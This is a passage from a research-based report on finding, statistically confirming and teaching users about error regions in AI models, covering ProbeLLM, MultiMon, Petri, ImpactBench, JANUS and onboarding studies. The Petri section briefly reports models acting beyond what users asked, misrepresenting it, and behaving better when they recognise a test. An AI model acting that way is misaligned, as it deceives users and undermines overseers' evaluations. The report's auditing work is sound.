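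| Language understanding (SuperGLUE) | 71% | 38% | 44% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 90% | 46% | 38% |
| Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | 75% | 45% | 35% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 78% | 56% | 40% |

ProbeLLM's lead is large, but the three methods were not compared under quite the same conditions. ProbeLLM starts its search from known failures, while the other two started from ordinary questions in the collections. They also used a different rule for failure, counting any answer to which a judge gave a low score. Huang and colleagues offer the figures only as a reference point.

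ProbeLLM also produced more groups of failures than the original tests did, for example 11 instead of 2 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But about half of that model's failures fitted no group, and the number of groups depends on which LLM writes the questions. When ProbeLLM tested GPT-5.2, it found five groups if GPT-5.2 wrote the questions and ten if either Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Llama 3.3 did. A team that runs the search once, with one LLM writing the questions, will therefore probably miss some patterns.

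Llama 3.3 was the weakest of the three models that wrote questions, yet GPT-5.2 failed 46% of Llama's questions, compared with 32% of Claude's and 29% of its own. Llama's questions may have been more revealing, but more of them may also have been flawed.

Four PhD students and one undergraduate checked a sample of questions and judged 93.6% of the reference answers correct. A wrong reference can make a correct answer look like a failure. If 6.4% of the references were wrong in the run where GPT-5.2 failed 29% of the questions, they could account for up to 22% of its failures. This share grows as the assistant improves, so someone has to read the failures before the team uses them.

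### Finding more cases in existing logs

A company's millions of ungraded conversations may already contain the failures that its collected cases miss, but grading them all would cost too much. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025), a program chooses which cases a person should label. The paper's example starts with GPT-5's wrong answer that Montreal is further north than London. The program might next pick a question about whether someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris should go north or south, which GPT-5 also got wrong. A person confirms that the two errors are of the same kind, and the program uses this label to choose another case.

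The method worked best when the program picked the cases where its predictions were least certain. Zhang and colleagues tested it on online comments, using known categories in place of error regions. The best version recognized comments in the "disagree" category with 85.8% accuracy after a person had labelled 250 of the 12,504 available, or 2%. But it needed careful tuning, which usually requires additional labelled cases. A version that was easier to set up reached 83% with 1,000 labels.

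The savings also depend on the category. A few hundred labels were enough for categories with a distinctive vocabulary, such as comments about women or Christians, while "disagree" and "sad" often needed many more. By analogy, wrong answers about medicines should be fairly easy to collect this way. Conversations in which the assistant accepted a false premise would probably need more labels, because they share few words.

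### Generating new failures from a pattern

An earlier system, MultiMon, had an LLM describe a failure pattern and then write new examples of it. *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (Tong, Jones and Steinhardt, 2023) describes its use on CLIP, a model whose text embeddings many image generators use. If CLIP gives "a shelf with a few books" and "a shelf with many books" nearly the same embedding, the generator will produce much the same picture for both, and at least one will be wrong.

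MultiMon first searches a large collection of sentences for pairs that CLIP treats as similar but another embedding model doesn't. An LLM then reads 150 such pairs and describes what they have in common, such as a failure to distinguish "few" from "many". Finally, an LLM uses each description to write new pairs. The system found 14 patterns. People checked the resulting pictures and found that image generators had failed on 80.0% of the new pairs, compared with 20.5% of the pairs from a baseline.

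Without the collected pairs, language models suggested only 2 of the 14 patterns, and their descriptions produced working examples 29.3% of the time. So a team shouldn't ask an LLM where an assistant is likely to fail and treat the reply as a finding.

MultiMon needs no answer key, so the idea is attractive for testing advice. A tester can already find contradictions by changing a detail that shouldn't matter, and could also change a detail that should matter and look for answers that stay the same. If an assistant gives a first-time climber and an experienced mountaineer the same plan for Mount Shasta, it has probably advised at least one of them badly.

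### Simulated users

The methods described so far mostly test one question at a time, but some failures develop over a conversation. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 15 LLMs did about 39% worse when they received equivalent instructions over several messages instead of one. Researchers test whole conversations cheaply by having an LLM play the user.

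Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, is a general tool for finding such failures. A tester writes a short description of a scenario. An "auditor" model then plays the user and simulates any software the assistant tries to operate, and a "judge" model scores the conversation. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) explains that the auditor can normally also go back to an earlier point and try a different approach.

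Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) tested each model in 362 conversations, running 181 scenarios with each of two auditors. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 rarely deceived users, while Grok 4 did so more often, typically by doing something the user hadn't asked for and then misrepresenting it. Newer models have since replaced all three. The scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because their absolute level depends on how many of the scenarios could provoke deception. Anthropic was also scoring its own models, but it has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit.

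A model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual. Petri 2.0 therefore has a program that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages, and Anthropic revised the scenarios. Together, these changes cut the rate at which Claude models recognized the test by a median of 47.3%. However, they also made the opportunities for bad behaviour that the testers had planted less obvious, and some models missed them. A later add-on, Dish, runs the model with the instructions and software it has in real use.

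Petri's standard scenarios test for behaviour such as deception, which is different from an honest mistake about a medicine. But Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* explains that testers can supply their own scenarios, so a team could use Petri to look for bad advice. The team should probably vary the background material it gives the auditor, since *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that this material can affect which behaviours the auditor elicits.

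ImpactBench is closer to advice. It includes 809 behaviours that experts or existing tests identify as good or bad, in subjects such as health, safety, finance and law. For each behaviour, an LLM wrote three scenarios, each with a teenage and an adult version. Ten models each had a six-turn conversation for every version, making 48,540 conversations in total. The simulated user improvises but has fixed objectives at certain turns. For example, a user choosing between two courses might mention at the third turn that the enrolment deadline is close, to test whether the assistant stops helping them weigh the options and just picks one.

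The models showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7% of the evaluations and avoided the harmful ones in 53.1%. Neither figure estimates how the models behave in ordinary use, because the simulated user was secretly trying to make the assistant fail.

### How simulated users differ from real ones

Simulated conversations can look convincing individually. In *TurnFlow* (2026), three annotators rated a set of them 4.4 out of 5 on average for naturalness, but the researchers warn that this rating doesn't show that the simulator reproduces the full range of real users.

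*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,000 real conversations on 16 subjects with conversations in which seven simulators attempted the same tasks. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. GPT-5.2 wrote 659 when told to act as "a human user" and 2,102 when given a persona that fitted the task. Most simulators also made fewer language errors than real users, and simulated users generally revealed more about themselves and praised the assistant more. A model trained on real users' messages came closest to real users overall, although its training data overlapped with the test conversations.

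The researchers infer that such tests may make assistants look better than they are. The tests seem especially likely to miss failures to ask a necessary question. If a simulated climber volunteers that they have never walked on snow, the assistant doesn't need to ask. ImpactBench partly addresses this by letting contributors specify facts that shape the user's behaviour but that the assistant isn't told. A tester could instruct the simulator to reveal such a fact only if the assistant asks.

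General health was one of the subjects where the simulators were worst at matching what real users knew. Real users' messages implied richer and more specific knowledge, so a team testing health advice should build its simulated users from real conversations where it can.

A team can't use even a realistic simulator to estimate how many people would follow a wrong answer, because an LLM playing a persuaded user isn't evidence that a person would be persuaded. Estimating that factor in the expected-harm formula still requires experiments with people.

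### Why the search drifts towards trivia

ProbeLLM's main weakness for studying advice is that it requires questions with definite answers. It can test what an assistant says about whether a drug interacts with grapefruit, but not about whether someone should leave their job. The scoring rule makes this worse by rewarding failures whether or not they would harm anyone. As assistants improve, the questions with definite answers that they fail most easily may be the obscure ones.

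This seems to have happened with GPT-5.2. Across four of the test collections, the average error rate fell from 75% for GPT-3.5 to 29% for GPT-5.2, and the number of groups from 16 to 5. One of the remaining groups concerned hyperfine splitting, a detail of a specialized laboratory technique. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that the failures of advanced models are increasingly confined to niche subjects. That may be true of questions with definite answers, but the search could not have detected poor advice about a career or a relationship.

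### Directing the search at consequential advice

The simplest remedy is to change the starting questions. ProbeLLM accepts any questions, so a team can replace the exam questions with real ones from the topics it has ranked highest for expected harm. MultiMon shows that a search can be steered toward a chosen topic. When it was restricted to sentences relevant to self-driving cars, 98.5% of the examples it generated were relevant, and 87.5% produced failures.

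The starting point alone won't keep the search on serious topics, because the Macro tree deliberately moves to new topics. A team could also weight each failure in the score by the chance that a user follows the wrong answer and the harm that would result. Suppose an assistant fails 60% of questions about spectroscopy and 10% of questions about combining medicines. If a spectroscopy failure has a weight of 0.01 and a medicine failure has a weight of 1, the first term of the score is 0.006 for spectroscopy and 0.1 for medicines. Each serious topic should also get a minimum number of tries, since ten questions on a topic with a 10% failure rate have a 35% chance of revealing no failures.

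Within a topic, the team can vary the user's circumstances and decide in advance what a good answer must do. The Shasta climb could produce these tests:

| What the tester changes | What a good answer does |
|---|---|
| The user says they have never climbed on snow | Adapts the plan to a beginner |
| The user doesn't mention their experience | Asks about it |
| The user says the climb will take eight hours | Questions the figure |
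| The user asks only for a start time | Also gives the rangers' turnaround time |
| The user later says they are leaving tonight | Keeps the safety advice |

Each requirement should have a source that a person can check, such as the rangers' published advice, a medicine's official leaflet or the tax authority's website. The team should save the relevant passage and its date, because the advice may change. If the sources conflict or don't settle the question, an expert should review the case before the team counts it as a failure.

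Requiring a source makes the search more reliable, but it also steers the search back towards factual questions. Breaking advice into smaller requirements helps, because anyone can check whether a climbing plan includes a turnaround time, even though there is no ideal plan to look up. Comparing answers for users who need different advice also helps. Neither method is enough for a question such as whether to leave a partner, where the assistant's main fault may be agreeing too readily with the user's side of the story.

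For those questions, a team needs simulated conversations and a judge that applies experts' criteria, which makes the results less reliable. In ImpactBench, the judge's verdict matched the experts' majority view in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. The judge's errors add noise to a fixed set of tests, but they can do more damage in an active search, because the program returns to whatever the judge marks as a failure and may spend much of the search on the judge's mistakes. Experts should therefore review the first few failures on each new topic before the program writes more questions like them.

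## Testing whether a suspected region is real

Some of the groups these searches find have a high error rate only by chance, and the team has to remove them before it tells users about any region.

### How a search finds regions that aren't there

Suppose an assistant gets 20% of its answers wrong overall, and a search finds a group of 20 questions about ferry times with 10 wrong answers. If ferry questions were no harder for the assistant than others, the chance of at least 10 errors would be about 0.0026, or one in 385. That looks like strong evidence. But if the program tried 500 independent groups of this size, luck alone should produce about

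500 × 0.0026 = 1.3

groups that look this bad, and there is a 73% chance of at least one. The program reports its worst groups, so the team is likely to see the unlucky ones.

In practice, candidate groups usually overlap. This doesn't change the expected number of false regions, but it makes them come in clusters. If "ferry times" looks bad by luck, "ferry times in summer" probably will too, so similar groups from the same search aren't independent evidence for each other.

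The usual remedy is to limit the false discovery rate, which is the average share of reported regions that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the standard method, ranks the groups by p-value, the chance of a result at least this extreme if the group were ordinary. With a limit of 10%, a group that stood out alone among 500 would need a p-value of 0.0002 or less. The ferry group would pass if at least 13 groups, including itself, had p-values no higher than its own, because luck should account for only 1.3 of the 13, or 10%.

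This correction requires a count of every group the program tried. If the team instead uses an LLM to find what a few hundred errors have in common, nobody has that count, so the team has to test the pattern on fresh cases.

*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang et al., 2026) measured how often LLM-driven searches without statistical tests report patterns that don't hold up. The searches looked, for example, for dishes whose recipes a model makes longer in French than in English. The researchers tried to reproduce each reported pattern with 100 new queries, and estimated that between 40% and nearly all of the patterns were false, depending on the search method. Reserving half the queries for testing and correcting for the number of patterns reduced this share to around the 10% target. These changes also lost about 36% of the true discoveries, because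 fewer queries were left for searching and the standard of evidence was higher. Searches for bad advice may have a different false discovery rate, but they often use LLMs similarly.

### Confirming a region on fresh cases

The team grades 60 new ferry questions and finds 18 wrong answers, or 30%. It leaves out the original 20 questions because the search selected them for their errors. The fall from 50% to 30% is unsurprising, since the groups that look worst tend to look that bad partly by chance. The 95% interval runs from about 20% to 43%, so the region is still not clearly worse than average.

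A larger sample could settle whether the region is real. If 60 of 200 fresh answers were wrong, the interval would be 24% to 37%, and the region would be real but milder than it first looked. If 44 of 200 were wrong, the interval would be 17% to 28%, and the team could drop the region or give it a low priority.

The team should fix the sample size in advance. If it checks after every answer and stops as soon as the interval clears 20%, it will confirm too many false regions. Madras and colleagues use e-values, which allow repeated checks. An e-value works like the winnings from a bet that the region is worse than average. In a simple version, the team starts with an imaginary $1, multiplies it by 1.5 for each wrong answer and by 0.875 for each right one. It has to choose these multipliers before grading. In an ordinary region the bet is fair:

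0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 0.875 = 1

In an ordinary region, the team therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever turning $1 into $20, however often it checks the results. After 18 wrong answers and 42 right ones, the team has $5.42. If the next 60 answers include 18 wrong ones, it has $29 and can stop. If they include only 12, it is back to about $1.16.

The 5% applies to each region separately. A team that checks 40 ordinary regions this way could expect to wrongly confirm up to two, so it has to correct for the number of regions at this stage too.

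### Comparing real properties with decoys

*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) estimates the effect of luck by creating fake properties, or decoys. Its procedure, JANUS, starts with a fixed list of yes-or-no properties, such as whether a question is long, and divides the cases into a discovery set and a holdout set.

1. For each property, subtract the error rate of the discovery cases without it from the error rate of those with it.
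2. Make each decoy by picking a property and shuffling its yes-or-no labels among the cases, while leaving the errors in place. If 30 of 80 questions were long, 30 random questions now carry the label "long", and any link between the label and the errors is due to luck.
3. Find the lowest threshold for the size of the difference, in either direction, at which the estimated share of false findings is at most 10%.
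4. Check the properties that pass on the holdout set. The difference must have the same direction and be at least 10 percentage points, with enough cases on both sides.

The estimate in step 3 is

false share = (share of decoys that pass × number of real properties) ÷ number of real properties that pass

Suppose there are 10 real properties and 200 decoys. If six real properties and ten decoys show a difference of at least 25 points, luck should account for 0.5 of the six, or 8%. If lowering the threshold to 20 points lets through seven real properties and 20 decoys, the estimate rises to 14%, so that threshold is too low.

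Repantis and colleagues applied JANUS to three sets of questions that Claude Haiku 4.5 had answered. They wrote the first set themselves. The other two, MuSiQue and LongBench v2, are public test collections. MuSiQue's questions combine facts from several paragraphs, and LongBench v2 tests understanding of long documents. The last row of the table comes from simulations with the same sample sizes and one planted pattern.

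| | Table look-ups | MuSiQue | LongBench v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 160 | 150 | 115 |
| Wrong answers | 58 | 66 | 59 |
| Properties tested | 10 | 7 | 41 |
| Passed the decoy threshold | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Confirmed on the holdout set | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Chance of confirming a true 15-point difference | 9% | 10% | 4% |

In the first set, the model had to find a code by looking through linked tables. It got 65% of the questions wrong when the path from project to code took three look-ups, and 7.5% when it took one. Five of the six confirmed properties involve these longer paths, so they amount to one pattern, which the researchers had built in. The sixth was that the model made fewer errors when the rows it needed were near the ends of the tables.

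The two zeros don't show that the model has no error regions in the public collections. With samples this small, JANUS would usually miss even a 15-point difference. For an 80% chance of confirming a pattern, it needed a difference of about 37 points on the first two sets and 47 on LongBench v2.

SliceLine, which searches combinations of labels, did report bad groups in the same collections. In one LongBench v2 group, 93% of the answers were wrong, compared with 51% overall. The group had three conditions: a relatively short document, a question that shared many words with it, and few named people, places or things. This result is still unconfirmed, because SliceLine selected the group for its high error rate and nobody tested it on new questions. With 41 properties, each present or absent, there are about 85,000 combinations of three conditions, and the sample had only 115 questions.

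Even if a combination of conditions were confirmed, that wouldn't show that each condition matters. The group SliceLine found in MuSiQue, which had a 55% error rate, was defined by two conditions, but one of them was true of 141 of the 150 questions and so excluded only nine.

In a separate analysis of LongBench v2, 20 of 34 properties had a difference of at least 10 points on the discovery questions. Only one beat the decoys, and its difference fell from 36 points to 5 on the holdout questions.

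Decoys had no advantage over Benjamini–Hochberg here. Both methods confirmed the same six properties and nothing in the public collections. Decoys did worse when the researchers shuffled the errors so that any finding had to be false. In the LongBench v2 setting, JANUS confirmed something in 8.5% of these runs, compared with 1.4% for Benjamini–Hochberg. Using 1,000 decoys instead of 100 reduced JANUS's rate to about 3.7%. A team that can calculate p-values should probably use Benjamini–Hochberg and keep the holdout check.

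Rare regions need especially large holdout sets. Repantis and colleagues give an approximate formula for the number of holdout cases needed. For an 80% chance of passing the minimum difference, it is

n ≈ 0.71 ÷ (d − c)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ s + p₀(1 − p₀) ÷ (1 − s)]

where p₁ and p₀ are the error rates inside and outside the region, d is the difference between them, c is the minimum difference, and s is the share of holdout cases inside the region. Suppose the rates are 40% and 20% and the minimum is 10 points. If 5% of the cases fall in the region, the team needs about 350. If it draws extra cases so that half fall in the region, it needs about 57.

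### Testing the description

A group can have a high error rate and still get a wrong description. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 15 computer science students and a model that recognizes objects in photographs. Each student saw 12 groups of up to 20 photographs and described where the model did badly. Of the 60 groups in the study, 20 came from Domino, 20 came from a similar method called PlaneSpot, and 20 were random samples of the model's errors. Three students described each group, which gave 180 descriptions.

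The researchers then looked for photographs that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 percentage points lower than on a comparison sample of the same object. They found enough photographs to test 136 descriptions, and 51% were correct. The figure was 73% for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors. Only Domino was clearly better than random errors.

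Descriptions that fitted their groups well were no more likely to be correct. Across both methods, descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs in their group were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the methods pick out only the failures within a kind of photograph. If a model misses a few giraffes behind trees, a method can group those photographs together even though the model finds most giraffes behind trees.

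The students also often disagreed. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the groups from the two methods, and three different descriptions for 30%.

The 51% may be too high, because the test photographs came from the same collection as the groups and could include the same pictures. The researchers also used a search program that ranked photographs by their similarity to the description, which favours typical views. The model recognized broccoli in 88% of the 100 most typical broccoli photographs but in only 58% of all broccoli photographs. The researchers partly corrected for this by choosing the comparison photographs in the same way.

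When the suspected region involves advice, sorting a random sample of fresh cases is safer than searching for cases that resemble the description. Two people who haven't seen the original group or the grades can each mark which cases fit, using only the description and what a user would know at that point. The team then checks how well the two agree and how many answers are wrong among the cases each person selected.

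Suppose two people each select 50 of 200 cases, and 40 are the same. Their kappa is 0.73. If 20 of one person's 50 cases and 19 of the other's have wrong answers, both selections have about twice the overall error rate of 20%, and the description works. If the two had only 15 cases in common, kappa would be 0.07, and the description would need rewriting whatever the error rates were. Replacing "a long trip" with "a trip of more than six hours" might be enough.

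Two careful sorters may still apply a failure description more accurately than ordinary users. In a teaching experiment by Stringham and colleagues, people got worse at predicting the model's errors in four subject areas, apparently because they applied failure descriptions to questions that didn't clearly fit.

A further check is possible when cases can fit a description to different degrees, rather than simply fitting it or not. *GH-ESD* (2025), a method for image models, keeps a suspected region only if errors become more common as cases fit the description more strongly. For example, if an assistant accepts users' unrealistic figures, it should err more often when the user's estimate is further off.

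### When a region expires

A confirmed region describes a particular assistant and the questions people asked it at the time. A new model version can remove the region or create another, even if average performance improves. GPT-4o, for example, had fewer error regions than GPT-3.5 on the school mathematics problems that Stringham and colleagues used.

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compares old and new versions of small open models. The updates raised average accuracy by 4 to 29 percentage points but also turned some right answers into wrong ones. In five of the updates, the old version solved 43 to 125 problems in one programming test, and the new version failed 10 to 17 of those.

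They also looked for a signal that would predict which answers an update breaks, but none worked best across all tasks and updates. On one exam collection, the new model's confidence had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.85 on questions the old version had got right. The AUC fell to between 0.59 and 0.63 when they included all questions, as a team without an answer key would have to. These results concern individual answers from small models, so they don't show how often whole regions move. They suggest that a team has to retest after an update and can't rely on the model's confidence to show what has changed.

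Tools and users can change a region too. Web search may correct outdated opening hours but introduce errors when the assistant reads the page for the wrong branch. If an assistant for mountain guides becomes popular with beginners, more of the climbing questions it receives may contain false assumptions, and its error rate can rise even if the model stays the same.

A reasonable rule is to retest whenever the model, its standing instructions or its tools change, whenever who uses it or what they ask changes markedly, and at least every three months. The three-month interval is a judgement, but some fixed interval is necessary because a provider may change a model without telling the team.

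At each retest, the team can first rerun its saved questions to check quickly whether old failures remain. It should base its decision on fresh questions, though, because a developer may have fixed the saved ones without fixing the region. The team also needs a fresh estimate of the overall error rate. It should keep the region if the whole interval for the region's error rate is above the overall rate, and retire it if the whole interval is below. If the interval includes the overall rate, the team should grade more cases, and keep any existing warning in the meantime if acting on an error could cause serious harm. A region whose error rate settles close to the overall rate is no longer an error region, even if its interval never falls entirely below that rate.

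The minimum record for each region could look like this, with invented entries.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Exact description | The user says how long the climb will take |
| When users can apply it | Before asking |
| Assistant tested | Model version, instructions, tools and date |
| How the team found it | Direct prompting, five runs, 31 candidate descriptions |
| Fresh-sample result | 41 of 100 wrong (32% to 51%), against 20% overall |
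| How it drew the sample | At random from one month's climbing questions |
| Grading standard | Rubric version and the rangers' advice, with its date |
| Agreement between two sorters | Kappa 0.73 |
| Saved questions | 50, with answers and grades |
| Next retest | In three months, or after any change listed above |

The team should also record the regions it rejected and how many cases it tested in each. Otherwise a later search may find the same chance cluster, and a new team member may mistake it for a discovery.

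## Teaching users the failure patterns before they start

Confirming a region helps users only if they recognize it when it comes up. Onboarding teaches users an assistant's strengths and failure patterns before they work with it, and so before they have seen it give a persuasive wrong answer. But they have to remember the lesson later and notice that it applies.

### What happens in an onboarding session

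Mozannar and colleagues designed a session to teach the regions that their IntegrAI algorithm finds. Their main experiment used the traffic-light task, with blurred photographs and an image-recognition program as the AI. The session goes like this:

1. The user practises on a few examples alone.
2. The user reads a "human-AI card". It explains what the AI takes in and produces, what data it learned from, and how accurate the AI and people are on average. It also lists kinds of cases where the AI does much better or worse than usual.
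3. The first lesson opens with a random example from one region. The user answers it, with the AI's answer in view and a button for adopting it.
4. The user finds out whether their own answer was right and whether the AI's was.
5. The user learns that the example belongs to a larger group. The screen shows a description of the group, how accurate people and the AI are on it, a gallery of other examples, and the rule to remember, such as ignoring the AI on highways at night. Other rules tell the user to rely on the AI.
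6. After one lesson for each region, the user repeats the lessons they got wrong.

The session relies on examples because earlier research suggests that people judge a new case by similar ones they remember. Users also decide whether to accept an answer before they hear the rule, so some will learn why they should have rejected a wrong answer just after accepting it.

Two of the researchers had tried another kind of lesson in *Teaching Humans When to Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2022). An algorithm chose the examples, and users wrote their own descriptions of where the AI did well or badly. This raised performance by 5% on questions about a passage of text, but the AI was simulated. Users may find a rule easier to remember if they write it themselves, but they may well get it wrong, as the students in the study by Johnson and colleagues often did.

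### Two experiments with different results

In the traffic-light experiment, 25 people first worked without the AI and then with it, to show where they relied on it wrongly. The researchers then recruited 50 new people for each of four groups, and everyone judged 20 images per condition:

- One group worked both alone and with the AI, without lessons.
- One group took the lessons and then worked with and without recommendations. A recommendation appeared beside the AI's answer when an image fell in one of the regions, and told the user to rely on the AI or ignore it.
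- One group saw the recommendations but had no lessons.
- One group had only practice and feedback on examples from regions that Domino had found, without descriptions or rules.

The second experiment used MMLU exam questions and GPT-3.5, which gave a one-sentence explanation with each answer. It left out the practice-only group, and participants answered 15 questions per condition. The table shows the share of final answers that were correct, which is called team accuracy when people worked with the AI.

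| | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| With AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| With AI, after lessons, plus recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| With AI and recommendations, no lessons | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| With AI, after practice and feedback only | 80.4% | – |

On traffic lights, people who had taken the lessons scored 5.4 percentage points higher than people who hadn't (the paper's introduction gives the gain as 5.2%). The difference was significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.042), and the published standard errors imply a 95% interval of about 2 to 9 points. People who had taken the lessons were also faster, taking 5.9 seconds per image instead of 7.8.

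It is less clear which part of the lessons helped. Practice and feedback alone didn't produce a significant gain, and Mozannar and colleagues conclude that familiarity with the task doesn't explain the improvement. But the full lessons beat practice and feedback alone by only 2.2 points, with a standard error of about 1.9, which is too small a difference to show that the full lessons worked better.

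The written descriptions probably contributed little. Seven of the ten mention traffic lights, which participants were trying to detect. Another describes "various scenes of city streets and highways with varying weather conditions, traffic, and signage", which would fit most photographs taken from a car. If the lessons taught people more than practice did, the example galleries seem a more likely reason than the descriptions.

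The lessons made no detectable difference on exam questions. The 95% interval runs from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of about 4, so a modest benefit is still possible. Everyone in both experiments, including people who took no lessons, had read the card about the AI. The comparison therefore measures what the lessons add to that short summary, not the effect of onboarding as a whole.

Recommendations without lessons lowered accuracy on exam questions by 5.2 points and added about six seconds per question. The researchers call the drop weakly significant, but with p = 0.10 after correction, it could fairly easily be due to chance. Some of the recommendations were poor. One description covered "various questions on different topics" with "multiple options to choose from", which was true of every question in the study. The paper's illustration of the screen shows this description alongside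 advice to ignore the AI on a question about which trait a child could inherit from his father, even though the AI had correctly chosen a gap between the teeth.

Even with better descriptions, the exam questions left little room for improvement. Ignoring an assistant pays only where the user would do better alone:

gain from ignoring the assistant = number of questions × (user's accuracy alone − assistant's accuracy)

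If an assistant answers 50% of the questions in a region correctly and the user would answer 40% correctly, a user who ignores it gets ten fewer right per hundred questions. People alone scored 20 points below GPT-3.5 on the exam questions, so there were probably few subjects where their own answers were better. On the traffic light task, people and the AI were about equally accurate overall, so each could make up for more of the other's mistakes.

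### Measuring whether users can foresee errors

Stringham and colleagues suspected that team accuracy was the wrong measure for the exam questions, because users can learn that the AI is bad at a subject and still accept its answer when they have no better one. They therefore set out to measure error anticipation, which is how often a person correctly predicts whether the assistant will be right.

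The 20 participants said whether they would use the AI for each of 20 multiple-choice questions, wouldn't use it, or were uncertain. They then took a lesson that used the descriptions from the earlier exam experiment, and judged the same questions again. This time, 18 of the 20 participants did better (p = 0.0009). The average improvement was 0.88 standard deviations, which is usually considered a large effect. People without a graduate background in computer science gained 20 percentage points, compared with 11 for the others.

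The results varied widely by subject, as this selection shows.

| Subject | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Sociology | 33% | 67% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| High-school computer science | 33% | 33% |
| Anatomy | 50% | 40% |
| High-school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

The descriptions mentioned almost all the subjects where participants' predictions improved and none of those where they got worse. Participants seem to have applied the rules to neighbouring subjects as well. One rule said that the AI tended to do well on sociology questions, and this apparently led participants to trust it too much on moral scenarios. They predicted failure on those 16 times before the lesson and only three times afterwards, although failure was the correct prediction. The opposite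 happened with machine learning and statistics, probably because participants applied a rule about the AI's weakness in quantitative questions.

The experiment had no control group that judged the questions twice without a lesson, so some of the improvement could come from thinking about the same questions again. That could hardly explain a rise from 13% to 87% on global facts, but it could explain part of a smaller gain. The experiment also didn't test whether people could apply the rules to new questions.

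The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. The researchers had first tried paid online workers, but even after rewriting the instructions, they were confident in only two of six workers' understanding of the task. Ordinary users might therefore find the rules harder to apply. The rules describe GPT-3.5, which is long out of date, so only the teaching method could apply to a current assistant.

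The scoring raises a more serious doubt. According to a caption in the paper, the study evaluated users on whether they chose "the correct options based on the onboarding". If so, participants could get credit for following a rule even when it didn't predict what GPT-3.5 actually did. The score on questions that matched none of the rules rose from 0% to 63%, apparently because the lesson had taught participants that "uncertain" was the expected reply. If five of each person's 20 questions were of this kind, as the paper seems to say, they alone raised the average score by about 16 points. The total improvement was between 11 and 20 points. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that people can learn short written rules, but much weaker evidence that they got better at predicting errors.

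### Team accuracy or error anticipation

Stringham and colleagues are still right that a lesson can succeed without raising team accuracy. In an invented example, four users learn that an assistant gets 40% of visa questions wrong. All four now know the same thing, but each user's results on their next 100 visa questions depend on how they use that knowledge.

| What the user does | Right | Wrong | Left open |
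|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the assistant anyway | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Answers from memory | 30 | 70 | 0 |
| Checks the embassy's website | 95 | 5 | 0 |
| Postpones the decision | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Participants in the exam experiment had to choose an answer, so they had only the first two options. Most assistant users can also look things up or ask somebody, and an experiment that rules this out will probably understate how much lessons can help. The fourth user also ranks last on team accuracy, although postponing a trip is usually better than arriving without a visa.

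Error anticipation has a different weakness if people can answer only "right" or "wrong". When 40% of the answers in a region are wrong, "right" is still the best prediction for every question, so a user who has learned the pattern and one who has never heard of it could give identical predictions. The problem grows as assistants improve, because fewer regions have an error rate above 50%. Asking for a probability, as Vafa and colleagues did, largely avoids this problem. A user who learns the visa pattern should go from, say, 90% confidence to 60%, and a study can record that change.

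For a team that wants to reduce harm, the most useful outcome to measure is what people do with wrong answers. The team can compare the share of wrong answers that users follow and the share of right answers that they reject, with and without the lesson. The first share is an input to the expected-harm formula, and the second shows whether the lesson has just made people distrust the assistant in general. If the results are disappointing, error anticipation can help explain why. If users foresee the errors and follow the answers anyway, they need an easier way to check, and a clearer description won't help much.

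Such a study has to be larger than the ones above. If a lesson reduces the share of wrong answers that people follow from 60% to 50%, and each participant sees one wrong answer, the team needs about 385 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Showing each person several wrong answers reduces the number of people needed.

### Lessons about AI in general

Failure patterns take a lot of work to find and may not apply to the next version of the assistant. A general lesson about AI would take less effort to prepare, and two randomized trials in medicine give some idea of how effective one might be.

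In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT health questions?*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025) tested two short lessons on Australian adults who had used ChatGPT and had no university education. Six members of the public helped design the lessons. Of the 592 people in the analysis, some watched a 3-minute-40-second animation, some looked through seven images with the same content, and the rest saw a government infographic about healthy eating.

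Participants then rated how likely they would be to ask ChatGPT various health questions, from 1 ("definitely avoid") to 5 ("definitely try"). The researchers classed general-knowledge questions, such as "What is gout?", as lower-risk. They classed questions that would usually need a clinician's judgement, such as whether an uncle with gout should take corticosteroids, as higher-risk.

| | Animation | Images | Control |
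|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to ask lower-risk questions | 3.94 | 3.90 | 3.89 |
| Intention to ask higher-risk questions | 2.42 | 2.69 | 3.12 |
| Trust in ChatGPT (out of 5) | 2.58 | 2.84 | 3.17 |

The lessons lowered trust and made people less willing to ask the higher-risk questions, but people were just as willing to ask lower-risk ones, such as what gout is. This is encouraging because a lesson that merely frightened people should have made them less willing to ask both kinds. On the higher-risk questions, the group that watched the animation differed from the control group by about 0.7 standard deviations, which is substantial for a video of under four minutes.

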